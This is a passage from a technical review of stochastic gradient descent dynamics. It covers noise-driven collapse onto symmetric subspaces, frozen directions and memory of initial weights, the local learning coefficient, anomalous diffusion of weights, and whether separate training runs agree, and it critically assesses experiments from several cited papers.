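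But random factors can shrink z in a typical run even while its average grows, as happened to small weights in the exactly solved network. After k steps,

log|z_k| = log|z₀| + Σ log|1 − ηhᵢ|,

and by the law of large numbers the sum is close to k times its mean. So z shrinks to zero in a typical run exactly when

E[log|1 − ηh|] < 0.

Suppose that h is −6 for half of the minibatches and 5 for the other half, so its average is −0.5. At η = 0.1, each step multiplies z by 1.6 or 0.5, as in the earlier example. After 100 steps, the average of z across runs is about 130 times its initial value, but in a typical run z has shrunk to about 10⁻⁵ of its initial value. The average is large because of a few runs that happen to draw h = −6 far more often than usual.

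At η = 0.01, the factors are 1.06 and 0.95. Their product is 1.007, so the same subspace now repels the weights. Expanding the logarithm to second order gives a threshold of

η > −2E[h]/E[h²],

or about 0.033 in the example. Larger minibatches raise the threshold, because they reduce the variation in h.

Chen and colleagues derive the corresponding condition for the continuous approximation. If dz = μz dt + ζz dW, then log z drifts at the rate μ − ½ζ², so z converges to zero when μ < ½ζ². They illustrate this with noise of strength ζθ and the loss ¼(θ² − μ)², which has minima at ±√μ and a local maximum at zero. When ζ exceeds √(2μ), the only long-run outcome is the local maximum, θ = 0. In simulations with μ = 1.5, the share of runs that ended there rose sharply near the predicted threshold of ζ ≈ 1.73.

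The calculation is harder to apply to a pair of real units, because they differ in many weights. Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization*, point out that noise acting equally in all perpendicular directions can trap the weights by itself only when there is one such direction. With k directions, the logarithm of the distance drifts at the rate μ + ½(k − 2)ζ². For k = 2 the noise has no net effect, and for larger k it pushes the weights away. Attraction in many dimensions therefore requires the noise to be concentrated in suitable directions, or the loss or weight decay to pull the weights in.

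### Experiments on collapse

Ziyin tested the role of symmetry by adding or removing it. In a linear regression with 200 inputs, one example per minibatch and no weight decay, SGD set no weights to zero at any learning rate. When Ziyin wrote each weight as a product of two trainable numbers, which adds a mirror symmetry, higher learning rates produced more zero weights. Products of two 200 × 200 matrices lost rank under strong noise, but kept full rank when Ziyin removed the symmetry by adding an identity matrix to each layer. These experiments isolate the effect of symmetry, though only in very simple models.

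Ziyin also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.1. With weight decay of 0.001, the 128 units in the second-to-last layer formed groups with strongly correlated activations. Without weight decay, such groups were rare, so gradient noise alone was evidently not enough to make them common in this network.

Chen and colleagues looked for the same effect in the weights of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, with GELU activation functions in place of ReLU. They measured the distance between two units i and j by

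2|wᵢ − wⱼ|²/(|wᵢ|² + |wⱼ|²),

which is zero for identical units and about 2 for unrelated ones. They counted units closer than 0.1 as identical, and units with weights below 10% of the layer's maximum as vanished. After 100,000 steps for VGG-16 and a million for ResNet-18, several layers contained large clusters of nearly identical units. Higher learning rates usually left fewer distinct units.

All of these runs used weight decay of 0.0005, and a higher learning rate also makes weight decay act faster, so the comparison does not separate the effect of noise from that of weight decay. A second experiment gives better evidence that noise reduces the number of distinct units. At a fixed learning rate, the number also fell when more of the examples were given wrong labels, with a fresh random choice for each minibatch.

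According to the theory, a smaller batch should act like a higher learning rate, but the number of distinct units changed irregularly with batch size. Chen and colleagues suggest that shuffled minibatches and random alterations to the training images may be the cause.

They also trained both networks at a learning rate of 0.1 and lowered it to 0.01 after 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 steps. The training loss and test accuracy had levelled off by 10,000 steps, but the number of distinct units kept falling. Runs with a later drop in learning rate had higher final test accuracy.

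The early learning rate can have a lasting effect even if the subspace starts to repel the weights after the drop. In the one-dimensional example, 100 steps at η = 0.1 typically shrink z so much that reversing the shrinkage takes about 3,200 steps at η = 0.01. Chen and colleagues argue that this delay improves generalization. In their linear model, strong noise suppresses the weaker patterns in the data, which are mostly accidental, and the strongest patterns recover first after the drop. For the image classifiers, the evidence is a correlation between fewer distinct units and better accuracy.

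Trapping can also build up over successive tasks. Ziyin trained a linear model with the added symmetry on ten regression tasks, starting each one from the previous task's weights. The number of parameters with zero gradient rose steadily. Adding weak Gaussian noise to the gradients, or a small fixed random offset to each weight, reduced this number to the level of a model without the symmetry.

### Merging units as percolation

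Percolation theory describes how separate points join into large clusters as links form between them. Ramachandran and Sra apply it to collapse by treating units, or larger parts of a network, as points and linking two of them when their weights become nearly equal. A link breaks if the weights move far enough apart. They assume that, on average, clusters merge faster than they split, and that the rate at which two clusters merge depends only on their sizes.

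If equal clusters merge in pairs, the model predicts that the largest cluster doubles in size in sudden jumps. These jumps happen at different times in different runs, so the variance of this size across runs, divided by its squared mean, should briefly rise to 1/8 at each doubling. The times of these peaks should form a geometric series.

Ramachandran and Sra compared two small networks of the same 32 units. One arranged them in a single flat layer and the other in a binary tree, where swapping any two sibling branches leaves the function unchanged. After 6,000 steps of SGD with weight decay, all units had merged into one cluster in 47% of the tree's 32 runs and none of the flat network's. The first variance peak in the tree had almost exactly the predicted height. But most cluster growth came from single units joining the largest cluster, and the later merges were spaced fairly evenly in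 time rather than geometrically, because weight decay set their pace. The task also made collapse easy, since a single unit could compute the target function.

In larger networks, they tracked the effective rank of one weight matrix instead of counting clusters. Effective rank is roughly the number of directions the matrix uses, and they looked for peaks in its variance across runs. To see how easily chance could produce a geometric series, they scrambled the timing of each variance curve 1,000 times while keeping its frequency content. A transformer that learned addition modulo 17 had three peaks, and no scrambled curve fitted a geometric series as well, although three points can fit one fairly easily. Scrambled curves did at least as well in 4.9% of cases for a network trained on heart disease records, 10.7% for Fashion-MNIST and 80.2% for German credit data. Four other datasets produced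 too few peaks to test.

Measurements inside the transformer also suggest that weight decay, rather than noise, drew its units together. Ramachandran and Sra followed pairs of units during training with AdamW. Without dropout, the gradient alone pushed the two units of a pair apart at 89% to 95% of the checkpoints, while weight decay pulled them together, and the effect of noise was several hundred times weaker than that of the average motion. Sudden spikes in the loss repeatedly interrupted the merging, and the largest cluster contained only 4% to 17% of the units that had not shrunk towards zero.

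## Flat directions and memory of the starting point

A network with more weights than training examples has flat directions that do not come from any symmetry. Moving along one of them leaves the outputs for the training examples unchanged but can change the outputs for new inputs. If training cannot move the weights in these directions, the starting point affects both the final weights and the function the network learns.

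### Frozen directions in linear regression

In a simple case, a network computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and trains on a single example, x = (1, 1) with target y = 2. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is (w₁ + w₂ − 2)(1, 1). Every step changes both weights by the same amount, so w₁ − w₂ keeps its initial value throughout training.

The loss is zero on the whole line w₁ + w₂ = 2. A run from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), while a run from (3, 0) ends at (2.5, −0.5). For the new input (1, −1), the first network outputs 0 and the second outputs 3. More training does not bring these outputs closer together.

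With N examples and d weights, every gradient is a combination of the N input vectors. The weights can therefore move in at most N independent directions, and at least d − N directions stay fixed. Training with minibatches leaves the same directions fixed, because minibatch gradients are combinations of the same vectors. Adding momentum also leaves them fixed if training starts with zero velocity. If the inputs point in random directions, the fixed directions contain on average a fraction (d − N)/d of the squared length of the initial weights.

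In the directions that can move, the gradient noise dies out as the network fits its data. Let eᵢ = w·xᵢ − yᵢ be the error on example i. The gradient on that example is eᵢxᵢ, so the total variance of the gradient noise satisfies

tr C ≤ (1/N) Σ eᵢ²|xᵢ|² ≤ 2L max|xᵢ|².

As the loss goes to zero, SGD's noise must vanish too. Suppose a network has three weights and two training examples, with inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and targets 1 and 2. If SGD picks one example at a time, each step multiplies the error on that example by 1 − η, where η is the learning rate, and leaves the other error unchanged. The weights converge to (1, 2, w₃), where w₃ is the initial value of the third weight.

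When a linear regression can fit all its examples and the learning rate is small enough for training to converge, SGD ends at the solution closest to its starting point, as gradient descent does. The order of the examples affects only the path it takes. Langevin training would instead keep wandering along the set of solutions, because its added noise does not fade.

### More weights than examples

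Li and Goldenfeld, in *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation-Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization*, study how this memory affects a large linear regression. The inputs are random, and each label is the output of a linear "teacher" with d weights plus a random error of variance D. These errors stay fixed during training, so a network with enough weights can fit them. A "student" of the same form learns from N examples by SGD, which includes each example in a step with probability q. They let d and N go to infinity at a fixed ratio α = d/N.

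In this limit, they reduce the d coupled equations to a single equation for one typical weight. From it they calculate the response R(t), the share of a small push to a weight that remains after a time t. Below α = 1, the response decays to zero and the student forgets its start. Above α = 1, it levels off at

(α − 1)/α.

This is the fraction of frozen directions, (d − N)/d, in terms of α. At α = 2, half of any small push to the parameters is permanent.

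Even below α = 1, forgetting the starting point can take a long time, because some directions become nearly flat as the number of weights approaches the number of examples. The characteristic time is proportional to 1/(q(1 − α)²), so it is 2,500 times as long at α = 0.99 as at α = 0.5.

Li and Goldenfeld also use the fluctuation–dissipation theorem to distinguish the two sides of the threshold. The theorem says that a system in thermal equilibrium recovers from a small push in the same way as from its own random fluctuations. If K(t) is the covariance between a weight's values at two moments a time t apart, and τ is the temperature, then

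R(t) = −(1/τ) dK/dt.

For example, Langevin training in a bowl of curvature h gives K(t) = (τ/h)e^(−ht). The formula then gives R(t) = e^(−ht), which is exactly how the effect of a push decays as the weight returns to the minimum.

They find that the theorem holds below α = 1 and fails above it. The failure is easy to see at α = 2, where R(t) never falls below ½. The theorem would then require K to keep decreasing forever at a constant rate or faster, but in a stationary process the covariance between two times cannot exceed the variance in magnitude.

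Calling the state below the threshold an equilibrium is more doubtful. The temperature that makes the theorem hold is half the average squared gap between the student's initial weights and the teacher's, so it depends on the starting point, which a true equilibrium temperature would not. Li and Goldenfeld also let the learning rate go to zero, which averages out the random choice of examples. Without weight decay, that choice then affects only the speed of training, and the student converges to the single best fit instead of sampling a distribution around it. At a finite learning rate, SGD would keep fluctuating around the best fit, because the student cannot fit every label and so the noise does not vanish.

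### Does memory explain generalization?

Let G be the average squared gap between the student's initial weights and the teacher's. If the student's weights start at zero, G equals r, the average squared size of the teacher's weights. After long training without weight decay, the average squared error on new examples is

D/(1 − α) for α < 1,

(α − 1)G/α + Dα/(α − 1) for α > 1.

At α = 2, this is G/2 + 2D. Half of the initial gap remains because the data leave half of the directions unconstrained. One D comes from the random error in the new label, and the other comes from fitting the errors in the training labels.

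The formulas reproduce double descent, in which the error on new examples peaks when a network has just enough weights to fit its data, then falls as the network grows. In simulations with 1,000 examples, the errors averaged over ten runs closely matched the formulas. Li and Goldenfeld attribute the fall to broken ergodicity, which confines training to a subspace set by the initial weights.

The table shows what the formulas give for D = 1 and a student that starts at zero. Before training, its error is 2 if r = 1 and 10 if r = 9.

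| α | Share of a push that persists | Training error | Error on new examples, r = 1 | Error on new examples, r = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0 | 11.09 | 11.82 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0 | 3.33 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 2.50 | 6.50 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0 | 2.05 | 8.45 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0 | 2.00 | 9.92 |

The confinement reduces the damage from label errors, as the fall in error from α = 1.1 to α = 2 shows, but it also stops the student from learning the frozen part of the teacher. For r = 9, the error rises again after α = 1.5. For r = 1, it keeps falling, but only towards the error of an untrained student. Training beats the untrained student only if (α − 1)/α is greater than D/G, so at α = 2 the initial gap G must be more than twice D.

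Memory of the starting point is also not necessary for this level of performance. Suppose the student's initial weights come from a Gaussian prior with the same variance in every direction. Training adjusts the weights in N directions to fit the data and leaves them at their random initial values in the others. Over many starts, the final weights follow exactly the Bayesian posterior that assumes error-free training labels. An ergodic process that sampled this posterior would therefore have the same expected error at any single late time as a run that remembers its start. Averaging the process's outputs over time would reduce the error further, because the random values in the directions that training leaves unchanged would cancel.

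The model also differs from ordinary networks in that adding weights makes the task harder. When d grows with N fixed, the teacher gains as many weights as the student, whereas widening an ordinary network leaves the task unchanged. Li and Goldenfeld note that random feature models, which pass the inputs through a fixed random layer, let the number of weights vary independently of the dimension of the data. They expect similar behavior in other architectures but have not demonstrated it.

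Another difference is that a nonlinear network's gradients change direction as the weights change, so training may later move them along a direction that was frozen earlier. Permanent freezing carries over most directly to lazy training, in which the network behaves almost like a linear model.

### Weight decay and the frozen directions

Weight decay removes the memory of the starting point. Each frozen component of the weights shrinks as e^(−λt), which is half the decay rate of the quadratic conserved quantities that come from symmetries. Li and Goldenfeld find the same exponential decay in the response, and their formula for the long-run error no longer contains the initial weights.

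Their formula also shows that forgetting the starting point can improve generalization. Take α = 2 and D = r = 1, with the full dataset at every step. A student that starts at zero has a final error of 2.50 without weight decay, 2.09 with λ = 0.1 and 1.78 with λ = 1. They sum the loss over the examples instead of averaging it, so each λ has a weaker effect than it would with an averaged loss. Only the student with λ = 1 ends below the untrained error of 2, so its generalization does not come from memory of the starting point.

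Li and Goldenfeld argue that, with weight decay, gradient noise improves generalization by helping the weights escape sharp minima. But they note that weight decay gives the linear model a single minimum, so the weights have no other minimum to escape to. In their formula for the final error, the sampling probability q appears only in the ratio λ/q. Leaving out examples reduces the average gradient from the data but not the gradient from weight decay, so a small q acts like stronger weight decay.

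SGD can forget its starting point without exploring the flat directions. Kunin and colleagues show that SGD on linear regression with weight decay ends up fluctuating around the minimum of the loss plus the weight penalty. When there are more weights (d) than examples (N), those fluctuations stay within the directions spanned by the inputs, while the other components shrink to zero. Every starting point leads to the same long-run distribution, so the process is ergodic, but that distribution has no spread in the other d − N directions.

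### The local learning coefficient

In nonlinear networks, the low-loss region can curve, branch and change width. Counting flat directions is then too crude a description, because some directions curve upwards only very slowly. A finer measure is the local learning coefficient, usually written λ but here Λ to avoid confusion with weight decay. It describes how fast the volume of low-loss parameters shrinks as the allowed loss falls. Let V(ε) be the volume of the points near a minimum θ* whose loss exceeds L(θ*) by less than ε. For small ε,

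V(ε) ≈ c ε^Λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant and m, the multiplicity, is a whole number that matters much less than Λ.

In a quadratic bowl with d weights, Λ = d/2. Each completely flat direction lowers Λ by ½. A direction in which the loss rises as the fourth power of the distance contributes ¼ instead of ½, so it lowers Λ half as much as a flat direction does. With a single weight, dividing ε by 10,000 divides the volume by 100 in a quadratic valley but only by 10 in a quartic one.

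Λ does not depend on the coordinates used for the weights, although volume does. A smooth change of coordinates multiplies the volume of a small neighbourhood by a nearly constant factor, which changes c but not the exponent. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) credits Lau and colleagues with proving this invariance and extending the coefficient to local minima.

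The coefficient comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for Bayesian models with flat directions. To leading order, a region's posterior probability with n examples is proportional to exp(−nL)n^(−Λ). With n = 50,000, a region whose Λ is lower by 1 is about 50,000 times as probable as another region with the same loss. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but does not apply directly to SGD. Applying it to SGD requires showing that the weights' movement during training also favors regions of low Λ.

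Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, examines this question for weak noise that is equally strong in all directions. One example is the loss x⁴y², which is zero on both axes. The valley around the x-axis widens towards the origin because the factor x⁴ makes its walls less steep. Noise constantly pushes the weights slightly up these walls, and the gradient pushes them back down and slightly towards the origin. On average, x drifts at a rate of −2/x, whose magnitude grows without limit as x approaches zero.

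Once the weights reach the origin, they move onto the y-axis, where the walls rise as the fourth power of the distance. Here Λ is ¼, compared with ½ on the x-axis. In the limit of weak noise, the weights never return to the x-axis, and their position no longer depends on where they started on it.

The similar loss x²y² is, up to a constant factor, the loss of a network that multiplies its input by two weights, x and y, when the target output is always zero. The loss is zero everywhere on both axes, but the weights drift along whichever axis they are on until they reach the origin, where they stop. With a learning rate η, this drift takes on the order of 1/η² steps, much longer than the descent to the axis.

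Larsson's general theorem identifies a candidate for the limiting motion on each part of the zero-loss set, with a pull towards parts with lower Λ. It does not prove that the process converges to this motion, or show how to join the motions on different parts into one process. The theorem requires a real-analytic loss, which rules out ReLU networks in general. Weight decay adds a pull towards the origin along the zero-loss set.

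The assumption about noise matters most for SGD. Larsson assumes the noise stays equally strong at zero loss, but an interpolating network trained by plain SGD would stop moving as soon as it reached zero loss. The result is therefore better evidence about Langevin training than about how most people train networks.

### Slower than Brownian motion

Researchers measured how far the weights travel before they linked the weights' movement to Λ. In Brownian motion, the typical distance from the start grows as the square root of the number of steps, so going twice as far takes four times as many steps. If the distance grows at a different rate, physicists call the movement anomalous diffusion.

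In 2017, Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry found that the distance from the initial weights grew only as the logarithm of the number of steps. At that rate, the weights are only twice as far from their starting point after a million steps as after 1,000. But *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes another experiment from 2017 in which the distance eventually grew as in ordinary diffusion.

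Chen, Qu and Gong (2020), in *Anomalous diffusion dynamics of learning in deep neural networks*, found that the weights at first moved faster than in Brownian motion and later more slowly. In the later stage, the squared distance they moved grew as the number of steps to the power 0.78, so doubling the distance took about six times as many steps.

Kunin and colleagues took five convolutional networks that had finished training on ImageNet and trained each for ten more passes through the data. The length of the steps stayed almost constant, but the distance from the pretrained weights kept growing as a power of the number of steps. In a stationary process confined to a bounded region, this distance would level off once the weights no longer depended on their starting values. Its continued growth suggests that ten passes were too few for this to happen, even though the networks' performance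 had stopped changing.

Weights can move slowly because the noise has weakened, so slow movement alone is not enough to infer the shape of the loss. *Comparing Dynamics* allowed for this by dividing the squared distance traveled by the strength of the noise, which varies with the weights even at a constant learning rate. Normalization layers can also slow movement. Without weight decay, the squared length of the weights that feed them eventually grows only as the square root of the number of steps. The squared distance those weights travel grows at the same rate, even if each step points in a random direction perpendicular to the current weight vector.

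### SGD as diffusion through a porous medium

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026), in *Almost Bayesian*, attribute the slowdown to the geometry of the low-loss region. They compare the weights to water seeping through soil, where narrow channels and dead ends delay its spread. They model this by replacing the time derivative in the Fokker–Planck equation with a fractional derivative, which depends on the whole history of the process.

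Their model combines Λ with a spectral dimension d_s, which measures how quickly the process reaches new places. After a time t, the volume it has visited grows as t^(d_s/2). They borrow a relation from the physics of fractals, according to which the distance from the start grows as

t^(d_s/(2Λ)).

The motion is Brownian if d_s = Λ and slower if d_s is smaller. They argue that d_s cannot exceed Λ late in training, because the weights cannot visit more low-loss volume than exists.

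The next step is to treat diffusion as equally strong in all directions within a small region where Λ is constant. Averaged over a length ξ, its strength is

D_ξ = ξ^(2 − 2Λ/d_s).

With suitable units, the steady state in the region is then a Gibbs distribution, proportional to exp(−L/D_ξ). If L is the average log loss on m examples, a Bayesian posterior contains the factor exp(−mL). The posterior is therefore proportional to the prior times the steady-state probability raised to the power mD_ξ. For example, if mD_ξ = 3 and SGD makes one parameter setting twice as probable as another with the same prior, the first is eight times as probable under the posterior.

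Hennick and De Baerdemacker interpret this adjustment as a correction for accessibility, since SGD cannot easily reach some regions that are probable under the posterior. The result is local, so it does not imply that SGD crosses barriers between regions. They add in the abstract that the steady state may not exist.

The assumptions about noise are hard to reconcile with SGD. The derivation starts with noise proportional to the curvature, so it disappears in flat directions, and then replaces it with noise that is equally strong in all directions. The proof that this replacement is accurate assumes a small learning rate or a large batch. But all the noise goes to zero in that limit, so the absolute error becomes small even if the approximation gets the relative strengths in different directions completely wrong.

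The borrowed relation also fails in a simple case. Suppose the loss curves upward in one direction and is flat in 99 others, so that Λ = ½. Noise of equal strength in all directions then produces ordinary Brownian motion along the flat directions. The visited volume grows as t^(99/2), so d_s = 99. The formula predicts that the distance grows as t⁹⁹, but it actually grows as t^(1/2). This happens because Λ measures how volume changes with the allowed loss, while the relation for fractals requires the rate at which volume changes with distance.

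### Tests of the porous picture

Hennick and De Baerdemacker tested the model on small networks that classify handwritten digits, language models trained on simple stories, and image classifiers. The table lists some of their estimates for the larger networks. The distance grows as t raised to the distance exponent, which would be 0.5 for ordinary diffusion.

| Network | Λ | Spectral dimension d_s | Distance exponent |
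|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-1M | 32 | 21.4 | 0.33 |
| TinyLlama-15M | 76.1 | 48.3 | 0.32 |
| TinyStories-33M | 39.3 | 38.7 | 0.49 |
| ResNet18 | 72.1 | 0.57 | 0.004 |
| ResNet34 | 73.5 | 0.62 | 0.004 |

Power laws fitted the recorded distances well, with R² of at least 0.98, but the fit supports the power law more than the porous explanation. Hennick and De Baerdemacker calculated d_s by multiplying the measured distance exponent by 2Λ, without measuring the volume that the weights visited. Finding d_s below Λ therefore only confirms that the exponent was below 0.5. The movement of the largest language model was almost indistinguishable from ordinary diffusion.

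The runs were also short. The language models continued training for 1,000 steps, and the image classifiers trained with SGD for 2,000 steps after an initial phase with Adam, all at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. With an exponent of 0.004, the distance grows by about 3% between the first step and the 2,000th, and almost any smooth curve would fit such a small change. The digit classifiers trained for longer, but they had batch normalization, which can slow the weights for the reason given above.

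The values of Λ are also uncertain. The estimator runs a Langevin sampler around the trained weights, with an extra force that keeps it nearby, and measures the average rise in loss. Λ̂, the estimate from n examples, is this rise multiplied by n/log n. An estimate of 39 is tiny for a model with tens of millions of weights, since Λ would be in the millions if every direction had ordinary curvature. The true value may well be far below the millions, but 39 could be too low because the sampler took only 400 draws and kept the early ones, taken when it was still close to the trained weights.

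Hennick and De Baerdemacker made the most direct comparison with a Bayesian posterior, using an artificial task in which a network separates two interlocking crescents of points. They trained 500 networks from different random weights, each with two hidden layers of 64 units, and grouped the solutions into clusters. They then used SGLD to estimate the posterior probability of each cluster. SGD favored one cluster more strongly than the posterior did, but after the adjustment for accessibility the two sets of probabilities nearly matched, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009 (identical distributions have a divergence of zero).

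Two choices made this match easier to achieve. The length ξ was set to 0.5 because that value brought the theory closest to the observed SGD solutions. The SGLD runs also started at SGD solutions with low loss and low Λ, so the sampler may have described the posterior near those solutions and missed other important regions. The theory also applies within a region where Λ is constant, but the test compared clusters across different regions.

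Hennick and De Baerdemacker describe diffusion as stronger where Λ is low. If d_s stays the same, their formula gives this result when ξ is greater than 1, but the opposite at the chosen length, ξ = 0.5.

Even a perfect match would not show that an individual run becomes independent of its starting point. The 500 solutions came from 500 random initializations, and the experiment recorded only where each run ended, not how long it spent in each cluster. As in linear regression, the distribution over many starts can match a posterior even if every run stays where its initial weights led it.

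## Whether separate runs agree in their parameters or in their outputs

Comparing one run over time with many separate runs is more informative about ergodicity than checking whether separate runs agree. If SGD mixes and has run for long enough, the networks it passes through late in a single run should vary as much as networks from different starting points. Two runs can end with different weights even if SGD is ergodic, just as two throws of a die usually differ although both follow the same distribution. Runs can also agree without ergodicity, because the data can force them to. In linear regression with more examples than weights, every run ends near the same best fit, however little it explores.

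*Deep Ensembles* (2019) compares networks saved at different points in one training run with networks trained from different random starts. Networks from the same run computed much more similar functions than networks from different starts, so a single run covered only part of the range of functions that training can reach. The runs may have been too short to reach a stationary distribution, but most runs in practice are also too short.

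### A steady loss with moving weights

In *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) found that the loss can level off without the weights settling at a minimum. They trained ResNet-101, an image classifier, on ImageNet with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and fell by a factor of 10 every 30 passes through the data. Between drops, the loss levelled off, but the length of the full gradient, which is zero at any minimum, stayed roughly the same.

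Constant learning rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 gave the same result over 90 passes. A run at 0.01 made no clear progress after about 50 passes, and its gradient had not shrunk after 300. The effect was even stronger in Transformer-XL, a language model trained on the WikiText-103 text collection. Each gradient estimate used 160,000 images or 900,000 pieces of text to keep sampling error small. In a ResNet on CIFAR-10, by contrast, the gradient did go to zero, as expected of a network that can fit all its examples.

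Zhang and colleagues explain the steady loss through invariant measures. Their simplest example is gradient descent without noise on

L = 100 sin θ₁ sin θ₂.

The largest curvature is 100, so gradient descent settles at a minimum if η is below 2/100 = 0.02. At η = 0.04, the weights keep jumping among a few points. The loss and the gradient keep changing too, but their averages over many steps converge. The long-run distribution puts some probability on each of these points.

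For any run of n steps, the average change in loss per step is

(L(θₙ) − L(θ₀))/n.

If the loss stays between fixed limits, its average change per step goes to zero as training continues, whatever the weights do. Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this for SGD with weight decay, under conditions on the initial weights that may not hold in practice. The result explains how the loss can stop improving without the weights reaching a minimum, but it is a weak kind of convergence. Time averages can keep changing forever even if the weights stay in a bounded region. Different runs may also approach different invariant measures, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim that training mixes over the whole parameter space.

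A persistent gradient does not show that the weights travel far, either. In a stationary state, a step must leave the average loss unchanged. If g is the minibatch gradient, this requires, to second order in η,

E|∇L|² = (η/2) E[gᵀ(∇²L)g].

With one weight, a curvature of 1, η = 0.1 and gradient noise of variance 1, the left side is about 0.053. The full gradient typically has a length of about 0.23, even though the weight only fluctuates around a single minimum.

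In ResNet-101, lower learning rates came with larger gradients, higher curvature and stronger noise. If curvature and noise were fixed, a lower learning rate would make the gradients smaller. The noise level also kept changing after the loss had settled, which suggests that these runs had not yet reached a stationary distribution.

### Forgetting in time averages

Chandramoorthy and colleagues assume only that the long-run average loss on each example does not depend on the starting point. Under this assumption, the weights of two runs can stay in different regions forever, and even their outputs can differ at every moment. For example, two runs that alternate between the same two functions satisfy the assumption even if they never compute the same function at the same time.

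They trained their four VGG16 networks with momentum at a learning rate of 0.01. They compared the paths of the second-layer weights by compressing each to two dimensions with t-SNE, which keeps close points together but can distort long distances. The paths occupied different parts of the plot, but they would probably have done so even if all four networks had computed the same function, because different random starts usually lead to different orderings of the hidden units. The plot therefore shows that the weights depend on their starting values, but not whether anything else about the networks does.

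The assumption fails in some simple cases. In the earlier regression on the single example x = (1, 1), runs from (0, 0) and (3, 0) end with outputs of 0 and 3 for the new input (1, −1). If the correct output is 0, their losses on that input stay at 0 and 4.5 forever.

Chandramoorthy and colleagues suggest that a high learning rate makes the ergodicity assumption more plausible, because the weights move between basins more often. They expect that at low learning rates, different starting points can lead to different long-run averages. Separate runs that agree at a constant learning rate therefore may not agree under a schedule that lowers the rate.

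### Short correlation times

Naveh and colleagues measured short correlation times for network outputs during Langevin training. They took this as a sign that the outputs may be ergodic, even if the weights take much longer to reach equilibrium.

Measuring an output's autocorrelation within one run can miss any change too slow to happen during that run. Suppose an output fluctuates around 0 in one basin and around 1 in another, and the two basins are equally likely. Within a basin, the fluctuations have a variance of 0.01 and last about ten steps, while crossing between basins takes 100 million steps. A run of 10,000 steps almost always stays in one basin, so the measured correlation vanishes after a few dozen steps. But the variance over the full distribution is 0.26, of which 0.25 comes from the gap between the basins, so the true correlation after 1,000 steps is about 0.96.

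For this reason, Naveh and colleagues treat the measured time as a lower bound on the true time. Several runs from different starting points would reveal the problem in this example, because some would average 0 and others 1.

They also argue that a network with far more weights than training examples has connected regions of low loss instead of isolated minima. This would remove many barriers, but the weights might still take a very long time to diffuse through one of these regions.

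### Sensitivity to small changes

In a chaotic process, tiny differences between starting points grow quickly. This is distinct from mixing, and neither implies the other. For example, the rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole part of the result also doubles small differences at every step. If a second copy of the rule acts on the numbers between 2 and 3, small differences still grow just as fast, but no path crosses from one interval to the other, so the combined process is not ergodic.

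SGD can also lose its dependence on the starting point without being chaotic. In the earlier example that led to the Cantor set, the distance between two runs with the same minibatches shrinks by a factor of three at every step, and the long-run distribution is the same from every starting point.

*The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) separated the effects of chaos from those of gradient noise. The researchers trained pairs of ResNet-20 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with identical initial weights and identical minibatches, and changed one copy slightly at a chosen moment. At the start of training, changing a single weight was enough to leave a high loss barrier on the straight line between the two trained networks. After only 0.5% of training, the same change led to much lower barriers. Halfway through, only changes about 10% as large as the initial weights still produced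 a barrier.

Reordering the units did not lower the barriers. The two copies' hidden layers responded less similarly to the same images when the change came earlier or was larger. Both findings suggest that the networks had learned different functions, although a better alignment method might have reduced the barriers. Kwok and colleagues also found that the distance between the two copies did not grow exponentially, whereas it would in a simple chaotic system.

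*Chaotic Dynamics are Intrinsic to Neural Network Training with SGD* likewise places most of the chaos in the initial phase. But networks that differed slightly at the start kept drifting apart after reaching their best performance. Their separation fitted a random walk combined with steady linear growth. Like the growing distances Kunin and colleagues measured, this continued drift suggests that the weights had not reached a stationary distribution.

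Pretrained networks are usually much less sensitive to small changes, but longer pretraining does not always help. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of the language model BERT from checkpoints after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. On two of the five language tasks, small changes led to the largest barriers when fine-tuning started from the last checkpoint. For OLMo, a newer language model, longer pretraining also made fine-tuning on mathematics problems less stable in some cases.

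### Runs that split partway

If SGD mixed within a normal training run, the final weights would be nearly independent of the weights a few percent of the way through. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) provide a way to test this in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They trained a network for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with different minibatches and different random alterations to the images. They then measured the error along the straight line between the copies' final weights, and called the copies connected if the error rose by less than 2 percentage points.

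| Network | Data | Share of training before the split that keeps copies connected |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST digits | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

When the copies split at initialization, the error between them rose to the level of random guessing in every network except LeNet. After the points in the table, gradient noise no longer affected which connected region a run ended in. These figures use test error. Measured by training error, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any point Frankle and colleagues tried.

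Copies that split later have less time to move apart, so Frankle and colleagues repeated the experiment for ResNet-20 and VGG-16 with a full training run after the split. They reset the learning rate to its high initial value for this run. The barriers were virtually the same as before, so the copies had stayed in the region they shared. This is strong evidence that the early path of training affects the parameters for at least as long as a normal run lasts.

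A loss barrier on the straight line between two networks is weaker evidence that they are separated. Frankle and colleagues point out that earlier studies found curved paths of constant loss between networks from different initializations. SGD could in principle follow such a path, but a run might not find it.

Noise in the first few steps of training may spread runs with the same initial weights over many basins, so that their final distribution hardly depends on those weights. Each run can still stay in its own basin after that, in which case its time average differs from the average over all runs.

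### Agreement between language models

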